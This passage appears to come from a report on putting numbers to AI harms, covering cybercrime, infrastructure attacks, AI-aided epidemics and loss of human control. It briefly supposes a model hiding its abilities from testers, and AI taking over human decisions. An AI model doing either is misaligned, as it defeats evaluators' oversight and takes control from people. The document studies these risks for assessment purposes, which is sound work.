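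They also calculate how much expected loss an analyst misses by relying on history alone. If the analyst accounts for an imagined catastrophe only to a degree π, between 0 and 1, the missing loss is (1 − π) × λ × ξ, where λ × ξ is the catastrophe's expected annual loss. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $500 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, so its expected loss is $500 million a year. If π is 0.2, the analyst's estimate is too low by 0.8 × $500 million = $400 million a year.

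This is correct if the underwriters are right on average. The model allows for errors in their cost estimates but assumes that the errors cancel out, which nothing guarantees for an event nobody has seen. If underwriters overestimate the cost of vivid stories, adding more stories will make the total less accurate. Carpenter and colleagues admit that without an observed catastrophe "there is no reality check", and they discuss what would happen if anxious underwriters inflated their figures. Keeping the writers and the underwriters independent should help, since people may become attached to a disaster they invented. The model also requires ξ to be finite, an assumption that Weitzman questioned for climate change and Cirillo and Taleb questioned for epidemics.

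Details that make a scenario's damage easier to calculate also make that exact scenario less likely. The chance of a bomb on a particular corner at eleven o'clock on a particular Tuesday is close to zero, so the underwriters have to estimate how often something like it would happen, and somebody must decide what counts as similar. Two scenarios about attacks on a power grid may describe largely the same risk, in which case adding their probabilities would count it twice. The terrorism programme mostly avoids the problem because it asks insurers to estimate their losses, not the probability of the attack. It is therefore good evidence that people can estimate the cost of a hypothetical disaster, but weaker evidence that they can estimate its frequency.

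Severity can be easier to estimate than probability if the scenario is specific enough, though companies often treat it as harder. That may be the proposal's most useful lesson for this report's question.

### How anyone could tell whether the numbers are right

Agreement among experts is only partly reassuring, because they may all have read the same papers. Murray and colleagues note that everyone on their panel could be far from the truth. The close match between people and simulated experts on probabilities is even weaker support for the estimates, since an AI model learns from what people have written and may repeat the prevailing opinion.

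Estimates of harm from cybercrime can be tested better, by comparing them with actual losses. Murray and colleagues explain that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and losses don't change, someone should find the mistake. One of their scenarios predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, ransomware attacks per criminal group will rise by enough that security firms should notice. The comparison will be imperfect because AI ability and criminal habits are both changing quickly. Murray and colleagues would also like to preregister predictions for controlled experiments on how much AI helps people with specific tasks.

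Researchers have directly tested some steps in the chain, such as which software flaws an AI model can exploit. But almost every step from a test score to the number of successful crimes is based on a specialist's opinion.

That link can fail in all the scenarios at once. If testers don't bring out all of a model's abilities, or if the model hides some of them, every estimate based on its score will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility, once included, to outweigh every other source of uncertainty. They also leave out some connections between the factors. If AI doubled the chance of success and the easier money attracted twice as many criminals, the damage would quadruple, but a specialist who considered the two factors separately might not foresee the increase in criminals.

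None of the totals covers every route to harm, either. The nine cyber scenarios favour attacks that are already common, and the researchers made no allowance for routes they hadn't listed. They defend this because their forecast covers only the next twelve months, when new kinds of attack will probably cause a small share of the damage. The defence is much weaker for catastrophes, where the worst case may well be something new. Carpenter's team can reduce the number of unimagined events but can't estimate the risk from those that remain, and they warn that working through many scenarios may make people too confident that they have covered everything.

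### Which AI harms can be put into numbers

How far an assessor can get depends on the danger. The table gives a rough sorting.

| Danger | Evidence on frequency | Evidence on harm | What an assessor could report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime for money | Many cases a year | Recorded losses in dollars | An estimate with a range, to compare with later losses |
| Attacks on power or water supplies | Few cases | Past blackouts and simulations | Wide ranges for both deaths and dollars |
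| An epidemic started with AI's help | Almost none | Past epidemics | A wide range for deaths and a bound or expert range for frequency |
| Loss of human control over AI | None | No agreed unit | Scenarios, with figures only for the parts that have a unit |

Even a sound method for estimating harm can understate loss of life if it measures harm only in dollars. Murray and colleagues include two scenarios of attacks on power and water supplies. They measure all harm in dollars for simplicity, but acknowledge that these attacks could kill people. If a town lost its clean water, the resulting deaths could add very little to the economic total.

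Deaths from an epidemic can be estimated better than one might expect. The mechanism of spread doesn't depend on whether the person who started it had help from an AI, so the ranges that researchers use for natural and accidental outbreaks are a reasonable starting point. The frequency of attacks is much harder to estimate. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets only a loose upper limit. By the rule applied to laboratory infections, 30 years without an attack would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3 in 30, or 10% a year. Those years also came before would-be attackers had access to capable AI.

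Researchers can narrow the question by making it conditional. Murray and colleagues cite work by Luca Righetti and John Halstead that starts from a hypothetical test result, in which AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza. Righetti and Halstead then ask how much this would increase the chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. The answer still relies on judgement, but a company that has run such a test can replace the hypothetical result with its own.

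Loss of control is the hardest case to quantify. Murray and colleagues believe their method could extend to it, though they note that there is no world without AI to use as a baseline. Wisakanto and colleagues put an AI that would "robustly disempower humanity" in their top band, next to disasters that kill more than 500 million people. Yet an AI could in principle take over all important decisions from humans without killing anyone, and a death toll would not measure that harm.

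An assessor could deal with this by separately estimating the probability that people permanently lose control, the probability that mass deaths follow, and the range of deaths if they do, with the world's population as an upper bound. An assessor can describe the harm of losing control peacefully but can't count it. Two people might agree on every probability and still disagree about how bad a peaceful loss of control would be, much as Kent's readers could accept his arithmetic and reject the value he placed on future generations.
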